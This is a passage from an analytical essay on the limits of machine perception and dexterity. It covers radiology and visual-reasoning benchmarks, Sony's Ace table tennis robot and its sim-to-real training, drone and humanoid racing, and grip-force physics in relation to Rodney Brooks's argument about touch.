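In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave five such models 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and asked for the single most specific diagnosis for each. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. OpenAI's o3 scored 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%. Yet Morton, in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, reports that these two did best among eight models on questions from Japan's radiology board examination and improved substantially on earlier models. Presumably the board questions depend more on medical knowledge and less on visual perception than the RadLE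 cases, which experts chose for their difficulty.

The gap on hard cases closed quickly. In November 2025 the same group tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the same 50 cases (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). It scored 51% through its public website and averaged 57% over three runs with more time to reason. It correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem after failing to locate the appendix.

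A second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, also scores confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder reports that radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. The best models now often answer correctly, but they express too much confidence in their wrong answers. Several would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

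Accuracy figures can also hide how a model reached its answers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 200 chest X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. A control that received only the text answered yes to 176 of the 200 questions. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered 197 questions and said yes every time, so it would have looked accurate on a set where most patients had the finding. Radiologists who read the same cases were more accurate than every system.

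In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real cases and reported another kind of failure, in which the models stop reading an image at the first finding. The set is small, and each case contains a feature chosen to defeat simple pattern matching, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary practice.

*ABRA* (2026) comes closest to isolating perception. In this benchmark, AI agents operate the software radiologists use to view and mark up scans. One version gives the agent the findings as data, and the other requires it to find them in the scan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% at marking findings when it was given them and 2% when it had to find them. Across all ten models, scores ranged from 69% to 100% with the findings provided and from 0% to 25% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped less, from 100% to 64%, at grading how suspicious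 a breast image looks, which needs less exact positioning. The software and procedure were the same in both versions, so nearly all of the loss comes from perception.

### Tasks that need no expertise

Multimodal models also fail at things children can do. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that need almost no language or knowledge, such as finding the odd shape out or following a tangled line to its end. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the six-year-olds in a smaller pilot study. Models found it especially hard to count stacked blocks when some were hidden behind others. According to The Decoder, people made no mistakes on this task, while the best model got 20.5%.

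These scores are already out of date. Alibaba reports scores of 65.7% for a fairly small model alone and 85.6% when it can write and run code (reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.8 27B*). The code presumably lets it crop, enlarge or measure parts of the picture. *ResVision* (2026), which changes how a model resizes and inspects pictures, supports the idea that models lose a lot of accuracy through the way they take in an image. Averaged over four models, it raised accuracy on BabyVision's questions about fine differences from 42% to 78%, but only from 40% to 51% on questions about following lines and paths.

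Following a line requires looking at one place, using what is there to decide where to look next, and repeating this many times. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) focuses on such tasks. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% (9 of 85 questions) and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. These results date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and BabyVision suggests that the models' low scores may not last.

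In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people had each answered it correctly on their own. Astra scored highest of the eight models tested, at 65.6%, although a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was right. It also scored highest on counting, at 27.5%.

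The counting figure needs careful interpretation because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models could already answer reliably. Arvind Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox, that the choice of tasks can produce the pattern, therefore applies strongly here. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra scored 82.7% and people scored 94.0% on counting benchmarks that had not gone through HumanSightBench's filtering. HumanSightBench does establish that there are still hundreds of simple questions that people get right and the best models get wrong three times in a row. Such repeated errors are a serious problem for a machine that has to work unsupervised.

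### When perceptual expertise falls quickly

The evidence supports the first half of the hypothesis well. Specialised networks reached or supported expert performance at identifying where photographs were taken and at screening mammograms, two tasks with plentiful labelled images and a fixed question. The evidence for the second half is more mixed.

Differences in equipment do cause problems. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the networks usually did worse on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. They could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. In effect, it had learned how common pneumonia was at its training hospitals, and those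 rates did not hold elsewhere.

Another kind of obstacle is that the correct answer may not be known for years. A mammogram that looked clear in 2015 may be recognized as a missed cancer only in 2017. But archives can make up for the wait. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening detects but only about half of interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably invisible at the time of screening, so the lower figure doesn't show that late labels made the program worse. Late labels seem to delay proof that a program works more than they delay its learning.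 The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in 2021, and its researchers could not publish the interval cancer results until 2026.

The rarity of a disease has been less of a barrier than the hypothesis predicts. A network trained only on labelled scans can't learn a disease from a handful of examples, yet general models improved from 30% to 57% on RadLE's difficult cases in about three months. Their training data presumably included descriptions of rare diseases from textbooks and case reports, which they can connect with shapes and textures learned from other images. Such knowledge does not help everywhere. On microscope images of cells and tissue, Rasheed and colleagues report that a specialised model scored 57.1, more than double Astra's 23.8 but still well below the 82.0 scored by people. The general models could often find the right cell nucleus but could not tell which type it was.

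The simple visual tasks don't fit the hypothesis if it is meant to cover general models. A computer can generate unlimited examples of tangled lines or block piles, with correct answers, so a network built for one of these tasks should learn it quickly. General models still fail many of them because they have to handle all such tasks with only what their training happened to include.

How precise the answer must be seems to be a better guide to how well these models perform. Astra matches people at questions about how objects are arranged in a flat picture, scoring 96.0 to their 95.8 in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison. But its error is over 40% larger than a specialised model's when estimating the distance to each point in a scene, and about 2.3 times as large when reconstructing a scene's three-dimensional shape from several views. A robot needs these measurements to put its hand in the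 right place.

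## Sports and races: games played with a body

Like chess, a sport has fixed rules and a score, but a machine that plays one must locate the ball, move a body in time to reach it, and cope with real air, rubber and wood. Sports therefore come close to the experiment that the game results lacked, because they keep the score but remove exact knowledge of the state, the perfect simulator and easy resets.

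Table tennis is the best-documented case. Roboticists have worked on it since 1983, but they often tested their machines against beginners or amateurs, with altered rules and equipment that limited speed and spin, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). In April 2026, Peter Dürr and colleagues at Sony AI reported in *Nature* that a robot called Ace had beaten highly trained players under competition rules. Ace is an arm with six rotating joints, mounted on a base that slides in two directions.

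*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes the shots such a robot must return. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and often reaches the other player in less than a quarter of a second. It can also spin at up to 1,000 radians (about 160 turns) per second, which bends its flight and changes its bounce.

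### Seeing the ball and its spin

Nine numbers describe the ball at any moment, three each for its position, velocity and spin. This hidden state is much easier to define than a patient's condition in a mammogram, but Ace still has to measure it in milliseconds. Nine cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and a computer combines their views to locate it to within millimetres.

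Spin is harder to measure because the ball is plain white and only its printed logo reveals the rotation. *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sony's system measures spin. Small motorised mirrors keep the ball within a telephoto lens's field of view, which is only about 1.8 degrees. An event camera behind the lens has pixels that send a signal only when their brightness changes. Because the mirrors follow the ball's flight, most of these changes come from its rotation.

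To find the spin, a program tries a value and calculates where each recorded change would have been on the ball at a single moment. The closer the value is to the true spin, the sharper the resulting image of the logo, so the program adjusts the value until the image is as sharp as possible. Hu and colleagues used this method on recordings to produce training labels for a neural network, which estimates spin during play with a delay of 3 milliseconds. In professional matches, the network's estimates differed from those of the original method by 8.8% in the rate of spin and 6.4 degrees in its axis. Three of these units watch the ball, because the logo is often visible from only some directions.

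Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the robot's total delay from sensing to action at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite human player. If a shot takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, Ace has about 230 left to move, whereas a person who waited to see the shot would have about 20. Human players therefore have to anticipate much of each shot, while Ace can wait to see it and still correct its stroke late, since its policy updates the arm's movement 1,000 times a second. In the 2025 matches it reacted quickly even to balls that had clipped the net, which AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) notes are rare and hard to simulate.

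### Practising in a simulator that is slightly wrong

Sony trained Ace's striking policy entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. During training, a second neural network, called a critic, estimated how well the policy was likely to do from a given situation, which helped show which actions to encourage. Because the robot doesn't need the critic during a match, the researchers could give the critic the exact state of the ball from the simulator, while the policy received only the kind of data that real sensors would supply. Dürr said he had not believed in this arrangement until he saw the results.

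Simulation gave Ace cheap practice, but what it practised was the simulator's version of table tennis. The ball's flight in that version follows an equation, which Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, write as:

m**a** = −½ C_D ρ A |**v**| **v** − C_M ρ V (**v** × **ω**) + m**g**

The left side is the ball's mass times its acceleration. The first term on the right is air resistance, which depends on the air's density ρ, the ball's cross-section A and the square of its speed. The second is the Magnus force, the sideways push on a spinning ball, where V is the ball's volume and ω its spin. The last term is gravity. At 20 metres per second, air resistance is about five times the ball's weight.

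Older models treated the coefficients C_D and C_M as constants. Conti and colleagues fitted them to tens of thousands of flights from 277 games and found that C_D at 17.5 metres per second varies between about 0.37 and 0.51 depending on the spin. Letting both coefficients vary with speed and spin reduced the typical error over a flight from 15.8 mm to 8.1 mm.

The bounce off the racket was a bigger problem. Conti and colleagues start with a formula for the bounce and add a neural network that predicts the formula's errors. The network uses the ball's motion relative to the racket and where it lands on the rubber. For shots unlike any in the data, the network's predictions could be badly wrong, so its correction fades out and the simulator relies on the formula.

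They then simulated real shots from just before the racket touched the ball until the ball landed. Their models predicted the landing point with a median error of 15 cm, compared with 37 cm for a widely used model from 2011. They describe this improvement as the difference between just returning the ball and being able to aim it. A quarter of the predictions were still off by about 25 cm or more. Errors in flight are usually below 2 cm, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from contact, where small differences in how the racket and ball meet have large effects.

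The simulator also has to predict the robot's own movements. Mukai and colleagues wanted to know the racket's position to within 4 mm and its angle to within 0.003 radians, and their model easily met both targets when compared with readings from the motors. But those readings measure how far the joints have turned and don't detect any bending in the arm beyond them. Conti and colleagues estimate that the racket's real position and angle can differ from those calculated from the motor readings by about 8 mm and 0.7 degrees (0.012 radians), roughly two and four times the targets.

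All these errors add to the simulation-to-reality gap. Besides making the simulator more accurate, engineers can train the policy to tolerate inaccuracy, an approach known as domain randomisation. They change the simulator's settings from one practice run to the next, such as friction, bounce, delay or sensor noise. Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, list it among the common remedies. The training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

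E_ξ [ R(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a set of simulator settings, drawn at random from a range the engineers choose. R is the total reward the policy receives under those settings, and E is the average over many draws.

Suppose a policy learns in a fixed simulator to aim 10 cm inside the far edge of the table. If the real racket is slightly bouncier than the simulated one, the ball may travel 15 cm too far and miss. If the simulator instead varied the racket's bounce at random, the same shot would fail in many practice runs, so the policy would learn to aim further inside the edge. It would become more reliable but play fewer shots that land close to the edge. If the real bounce lay outside the range used in training, the randomisation might not help at all.

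Sony's work on serves gives a small test of the idea. For the 2025 matches, the researchers searched for good serves in a simulator that always tossed the ball the same way, then tried them on the robot and discarded those that failed. For the 2026 matches, they varied the simulated toss, and far fewer serves failed on the robot, as Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes.

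Bi and colleagues tried to reduce the gap between simulation and real play without retraining the robot's policy, which acts on a forecast of the ball's path. During training, this forecast comes from the physics simulator. For real play, they replaced it with one from a neural network trained on about 100,000 recorded ball flights, and they report that the robot performed better.

Even with a good simulator, Ace needed real opponents. AlphaGo Zero could rely on self-play, but Sony had to test Ace against increasingly strong players to find out what shots they hit, then add those shots to the simulated practice. Real matches also revealed mistakes in the simulator's physics. Dürr's team didn't learn that it overestimated air resistance on very fast shots until Ace faced people who could hit them. The simulator was least accurate for the shots that strong players use to win points.

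### Results against professionals

The Nature paper covers matches from April 2025. Ace played five elite players, who each had more than ten years of experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week, and won three of the matches. It lost both its matches against professionals, though it took one game. It returned over 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 radians per second, less than half of the highest spin in the sport. Gizmodo reports that Ace won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025.

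Sony then changed several things at once. It gave the policy about twice as many adjustable values and the critic about eight times as many, fitted stronger motors to two joints, made parts of the robot lighter, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. It also added a reward for moving early to where Ace would need to hit the ball. Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight professionals in best-of-three matches.

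| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's matches, won–lost | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takako Nagao | 195 (women) | 3–0 | No |
| Maki Shiomi | 32 (women) | 3–1, then 2–0 on a later date | No |
| Daito Ono | 296 (men) | 0–3 | No |
| Shunsuke Okano | 179 (men) | 2–0 | No |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 3–0 | Yes |
| Tonin Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1–2 | Yes |
| Fumiya Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1–1 | Yes |
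| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 2–0 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of these 24 matches. Mukai and colleagues, who also work at Sony, report that Ace beat eight of nine professionals in the spring, rather than seven of eight.

Ace won 10 of 14 matches without outside umpires and 7 of 10 with them, almost the same rate, so the lack of umpires doesn't seem to have helped it. The matches may not have quite followed the international rules that Sony cites, since four games ended 11–10 and those rules normally require a two-point lead. Nature Asia says that the 2025 matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league, which might explain the scores.

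The difference between Ace's results against women and men is much larger. Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men. After losing to Ace, Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The results fit her guess about women better than her guess about men, since Ono, who has never ranked higher than 296th, won all three of his matches against Ace. Hirano thought that men with better serves or more power could break through Ace's defence. Sony's measurements suggest that spin also mattered, since Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did but could not match their most extreme spins.

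Every opponent was also playing Ace for the first time, and people might do better once they got used to it. If Sony's list gives the matches in the order of play, Ryuzaki lost his first match 3–11, 2–11 and then won the next two. Shiomi, however, won one of her four matches in February and neither of her two in March, though Sony may have improved Ace in between. Nobody has reported searching this version of Ace for weaknesses in the way that exposed KataGo's.

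Ace's tactics were fairly simple. Its policy can play nine kinds of shot, combining three directions with three choices of spin, and the system varies them to be less predictable. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said of the 2025 version that most of the learning was in how to strike the ball and that tactics and strategy still had room to improve. Ace therefore beat professionals largely through consistent and very quick physical play, rather than through tactics, the part of table tennis that most resembles chess. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Moravec's paradox.

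### A robot and a room built for one sport

John Billingsley, who started the robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques" and that its all-seeing cameras left a two-eyed human little chance (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*). Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, said it would be easy to build a machine that fired the ball faster than anyone could return it, but that Sony had tried to keep Ace's speed and reach close to those of a skilled athlete.

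How the cameras simplified the task matters more here than whether they were fair. The robot has to track one ball of known size, with a known logo, in a space its designers chose. The court is a controlled setting, like a car factory, whereas a plumbing robot could not count on having nine calibrated cameras around every pipe.

The body was just as specialised. According to Mukai and colleagues, no industrial robot on the market had the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals. In earlier experiments with a commercial arm, air resistance on the racket sometimes triggered an alarm that stopped the arm. Sony designed its own arm around the movements of skilled players and used a computer to shape four of its parts, cutting their combined mass by almost a third. Ace can complete a full swing every 0.8 seconds, and its racket reaches 22 metres per second.

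Ace, which can beat an Olympic medallist, also needed some allowances. Players did not change ends, for safety, and Ace serves with one hand under an exception meant for people with a physical disability. It doesn't pick up the ball itself; a separate machine drops it into a small cup beside the racket.

### Drones and running robots

Drone racing partly answers Billingsley's objection, because a racing drone can carry its own camera. In 2023 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions using only its onboard camera and motion sensors. Its designers trained it in simulation and corrected the simulator with data from real flights, much as Sony did. In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a championship in Abu Dhabi, which ESA (2025) calls the first win by an autonomous drone over human champions in an international competition.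 Its human opponents included finalists from a leading drone-racing cup, according to UAS Vision's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race*.

In the next contest, in January 2026, the human side won. The world champion, Minchan Kim, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in a best-of-nine final, as Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. They were tied at four wins each before the last race, according to DroneDJ, and Bernama reports that the drone then hit a gate and failed to recover. A result this close doesn't show that either side was faster. The crash does suggest that the drone still had trouble recovering from collisions, perhaps because a damaged or tumbling drone is harder to simulate than one in normal flight.

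Running robots have improved even more abruptly. In April 2025, the winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. O'Brien reports that a humanoid in the next year's race beat the human world record of about 57 minutes. That is a large gain in speed and endurance, whether or not the robot steered itself.

Who steers the robot matters more for what the result shows about automation. If a person chooses the path by remote control, the robot still balances and places its feet, but the person does much of the seeing and deciding. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2025, people controlled some of the robots remotely. The winner of the 1,500 metres took about six and a half minutes, nearly twice the human record. The course matters too, since a prepared road tests much less of a runner's skill than a crowded pavement or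 a muddy hillside. O'Brien gives neither the 2026 winner's time nor the conditions of its run, so his report supports a claim about speed but not about navigating unfamiliar places.

Ace and the racing drones support a stronger conclusion, because they had to perceive and act for themselves. Machines can reach professional level at fast physical skills without exact information about the state or an exact simulator, provided the task is narrow, has a clear score and involves physics that engineers can model closely enough for simulated practice to carry over to the real world. Table tennis meets these conditions largely because each contact lasts an instant and the ball then flies free, so a policy has time to correct for a bad prediction before the next contact. When a plumber tightens a corroded joint, there is no such interval, because the tool and the pipe stay in contact throughout and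 each small slip changes the forces that follow.

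## Touch, force and handling objects

Holding a wet glass takes the same unbroken contact as tightening a pipe joint, but the physics is simple enough to work out on paper. Suppose a robot holds a glass of mass *m* between two fingers, which press on opposite sides with a force *N* each. Gravity pulls the glass down with a force of *mg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Friction at each finger can hold up at most μ*N*, where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number that depends on the two surfaces. The glass stays in place only if

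2μN ≥ mg, which means N ≥ mg / (2μ)

A 0.3 kg glass weighs 2.94 newtons (N). If it is dry and the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, each of two opposing fingers must press with at least 2.9 N. If soapy water lowers μ to 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 N. Lifting the soapy glass briskly, with an upward acceleration of 2 m/s², raises the minimum to 8.9 N. Too much force breaks a thin glass or crumples a paper cup, so the robot must keep its grip between two limits. The lower limit depends on friction, which a camera doesn't measure.

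It also has very little time to correct a mistake. Suppose each finger presses with 3.5 N, comfortably enough to hold a dry glass, but lands on a wet patch. Friction supports only 1.4 N of the weight, and the glass accelerates downward at about 5 m/s². It falls about a centimetre in the first 60 milliseconds and 10 centimetres in the first 200.

Johansson and Westling (1984), in *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, measured how people adjust their grip to friction. Nine volunteers lifted a small object, usually weighing 400 g, between thumb and index finger. The gripping surfaces were sandpaper, suede or silk, and the room was too dim for the volunteers to see which. They pressed harder on the more slippery surfaces, but only slightly harder than they needed to hold the object. The experimenters found that minimum force by asking them to part their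 fingers slowly until the object dropped. Washing the volunteers' hands, which changed the friction but not the texture, also changed their grip.

People began adjusting to a new surface about a tenth of a second after their fingers closed. If the object still slipped a little, they corrected the balance between grip and lifting force 60 to 80 milliseconds later, usually without noticing the slip. The wet glass would have dropped by about 0.9 to 1.6 centimetres.

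### Why a backflip is easier to simulate

A robot in the middle of a backflip touches nothing. Its motion depends on gravity and the masses of its parts, which its makers know. Its feet land on a hard floor, usually with more than enough friction to keep them from slipping. Engineers can therefore train a policy for the whole body in simulation, and small errors in the simulator lead to small errors in the landing, which the policy can learn to correct.

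Handling an object is different because the forces change abruptly. At every point where two surfaces might meet, a simulator has to work out which of three conditions holds:

- The surfaces are apart, and there is no force between them.
- They touch and stick. Friction takes whatever value prevents sliding, up to μN.
- They touch and slide. Friction equals μN and opposes the motion.

A tiny error in simulated friction can make a robot hold a glass in simulation that it would drop in reality. With a grip of 3.5 N per finger, the glass stays up if the coefficient of friction is above 0.42. If the simulator uses 0.43 and the real value is 0.41, the robot succeeds in every simulated run and drops the glass in the kitchen. In table tennis, a similar error in the racket's bounce would move the ball's landing point, but Ace would still often get the shot on the table.

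The difficulty grows with the number of contacts. Each of five fingertips can be apart from the glass, sticking to it or sliding on it, which makes 243 combinations, and the glass may also be touching a rack or another glass. If the simulator treats objects as perfectly rigid, the laws of motion sometimes don't determine how much force passes through each contact, just as they don't determine how a four-legged table's weight is divided among its legs. Programmers often get around this by treating surfaces as very stiff springs, but the simulated glass may then creep out of a grip that would hold a real one.

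Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* lists friction and squishy materials among the details that make easy simulated tasks fail in reality, and gives this gap as the reason a robot that does parkour can't wash dishes. Domain randomisation, which helps with the bounce of a ball, only partly solves this problem. If the simulator varies the friction coefficient μ between 0.2 and 0.5 and the policy can't sense the current value, it must always press with at least 7.4 N. That is two and a half times the force the dry glass needs, and it may break a delicate one.

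### Position control, force control and an imaginary spring

Most robot arms use position control, in which the software sets a target position and the motors push as hard as necessary to reach it. This works well in free space, but if the target lies slightly inside a solid object, the motors keep pushing. Force control regulates how hard the robot pushes, as well as or instead of where it goes.

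Roboticists have known for more than 40 years how to combine the two, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). They program the arm to behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target:

F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

*x* and *v* are the hand's actual position and velocity, and *x_d* and *v_d* are the desired ones. *K* is the stiffness of the spring, in newtons per metre. *D* is the strength of the shock absorber, which resists unwanted motion and keeps the hand from bouncing. When the hand is still, only the spring produces force, so an error of 1 mm produces 10 N at a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and 0.5 N at 500 N/m.

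Suppose each finger should press on the glass with 4 N. The software sets the finger's target position 8 mm inside the glass's surface with the soft spring and 0.4 mm inside with the stiff one. If the robot's estimate of where the surface lies is wrong by 1 mm, the soft finger presses with 3.5 or 4.5 N, both of which hold a dry glass safely. The stiff finger presses with 14 N or doesn't touch the glass.

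A soft arm sags under load. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, it would sag by 6 mm under the weight of the glass. Engineers therefore choose a different stiffness for each direction. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on humanoids at Boston Dynamics for many years, gives the example of a robot writing on a whiteboard. Its arm acts like a spring that is soft toward the board, to keep the marker's pressure steady, and stiff along the board, to form the letters accurately.

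The engineer who chooses these values has to know a lot about the robot, the task and the surroundings. That is practical for a factory robot with one job, but not for one that has to handle whatever it finds in a kitchen. Better motors have removed part of the difficulty. In the electric motors now common in legged robots, current is nearly proportional to force, so the motor can serve as a force sensor.

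Learned policies mostly don't specify force, though. The one that moved the chess king, for example, output target positions for the joints. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models basically learn to move from one pose to another. Such a model can still press on an object by aiming slightly past its surface, but the force depends on the arm's stiffness and on how accurately the model has located the surface.

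### What moving slowly can and can't fix

Many robots get by without good force control because they move slowly. When a hand of effective mass *m* runs into something at speed *v*, its energy of motion, ½mv², goes into compressing the spring, which stores ½Kx². Setting the two equal gives a peak force of

F = v√(mK)

A 2 kg robot hand with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m hits an object with a peak force of 71 N at half a metre per second and 2.8 N at 2 centimetres per second. A robot can therefore keep contact forces low by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car. A driver who creeps forward can place the chair precisely by controlling only the car's position. Quanta Magazine gives the same reason why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

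Slow robots can be useful, and Kuindersma himself says that not every useful task needs force control. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually succeeded at assembling parts and folding towels, though it took tens of minutes. Much of that delay may have come from the model's computing rather than from caution during contact.

Moving slowly does not reduce the grip force a robot needs, because speed does not appear in the formula mg/(2μ). A robot that lifts a wet glass slowly still needs 7.4 N per finger, and if it presses with 3.5 N, the glass falls just as fast. Going slowly protects the glass from collisions and gives the robot more time to look, but it provides no measurement of how slippery the glass is.

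### Brooks's argument

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, argues that the companies building humanoid robots are spending enormous sums on training that cannot work. He used simple robot grippers at Stanford in the 1970s, and a company he later founded, Rethink Robotics, manufactured them. He also has a commercial interest, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he reports that investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. His argument has four premises:

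1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already worked out how to record and represent them. Nobody has done this for touch.
3. Companies are training humanoids mostly on video and recorded movements, with little or no data on touch.
4. Video and movements alone don't contain enough information for a machine to learn dexterity.

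He concludes that this training will not produce dexterous robots, however much data the companies collect.

Brooks supports the premise about human touch with a pair of videos and a count of touch receptors. He says the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The number 17,000 is right, but it refers to nerve fibres. Johansson and Vallbo (1983), in *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand*, describe 17,000 "units", each made up of a fibre and the endings it serves. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, estimate that a hand has more than 155,000 endings of one kind alone, the Meissner corpuscles, with about 40 to each fibre. Brooks therefore understates the number of receptors, though the number of fibres is probably the better guide to how much information reaches the brain.

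The fibres fall into four types. The counts below are from Corniani and Saal, and the descriptions follow Johansson and Vallbo.

| Fibre type | What excites it most | Fibres in one hand | Fibres per cm² at the fingertip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting, type I | Skin in motion, slow flutter | 7,310 | 141 |
| Slowly adapting, type I | Steady pressure, edges of objects | 4,250 | 70 |
| Slowly adapting, type II | Stretching of the skin | 3,230 | about 12 |
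| Fast-adapting, type II | Fast vibration, down to movements of a thousandth of a millimetre | 2,200 | about 25 |

The fingertip densities add up to about 250 fibres per square centimetre, so 1,000 fibres would need about 4 square centimetres, roughly the whole pad of a finger. Because the density drops sharply within the last segment of the finger, 1,000 seems somewhat high for the tip, but this doesn't undermine the premise. The table also shows why "a touch sensor" can mean very different things. A device that measures only steady pressure would miss the vibrations that accompany a slip and the skin stretch that shows which way an object is pulling.

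### What people can do with numb fingers

Two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Umeå show a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it. In the first, she takes seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The demonstration covers only one person and one task.

Johansson and Westling also tested three of their nine volunteers with a numb thumb and index finger. The volunteers could still lift the object when it was covered in sandpaper or suede, but the silk usually slipped. The automatic correction disappeared, even when the fingers slid over the object and left it standing on the table. The volunteers coped by deliberately gripping harder, and then did so for all three surfaces. When the lifting force began to rise, their grip was typically five times as strong as normal.

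*Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* reports a milder effect. People with numbed digits lifted a 665 g object without dropping it, using about the same grip force as before. The paper suggests that its results differed because earlier studies used lighter objects and a two-finger pinch, and that sensation left in the hand and forearm may have helped. Excessive grip force is still the usual finding. According to *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, anaesthesia studies have repeatedly found it, and thicker gloves, which dull touch more, also raise grip force more.

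Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) tested a more precise task in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*. Eleven people moved metal pegs, 6 mm across, into 6.5 mm holes. With the thumb and two fingers numb, all of them completed the task, but they took markedly longer and used different forces. They also watched their hands more closely, which made up for only part of the lost touch. In the first experiment, with five people, the eyes were normally about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand when placing pegs, but only 73 milliseconds ahead when the fingers were numb. Salt-water injections did not cause such changes.

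These results support a narrower premise than the one Brooks needs. People without feeling in their fingertips can still do many delicate things, but they have to grip harder, look closely and work more slowly. Many robots work the same way. This strategy would fail with an object that is too fragile to grip hard or that is out of sight, such as a shirt that has to be found by feel in a crammed gym bag, an example from Scientific American.

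The numbed volunteers also had two advantages over a robot. The nerves in their arms still sensed force, and they had handled objects with normal touch all their lives. *How predictive is grip force control in the complete absence* concludes that people need at least intermittent feedback to keep their grip predictions accurate. A policy that has never had force data has no such experience.

### Is touch missing from the training?

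Brooks's comparison with speech, images and text is less convincing than his evidence about hands. He points out that speech recognition built on decades of work by telephone engineers, who had found out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and that image recognition used convolutional networks, whose design copies features of the visual cortex. But vision transformers, which have much less of this structure built in, also label images very well, so such structure may matter less than he thinks. A better reason to worry about touch is that nobody had a reason to record it, whereas people had been recording sounds, pictures and text for their own use long before anyone trained a network on them.

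Brooks's claim about what companies were doing in 2025 was well supported at the time. Figure had announced that it would teach its robots from everyday videos of people, and Tesla was reported to be moving to cameras alone. In other projects, people record examples by steering robots remotely, but they feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses from published videos that such robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, but when a hand presses on something solid, a 1-centimetre error in position changes the force by 5 N at a stiffness of 500 N/m and by 100 N at 10,000 N/m.

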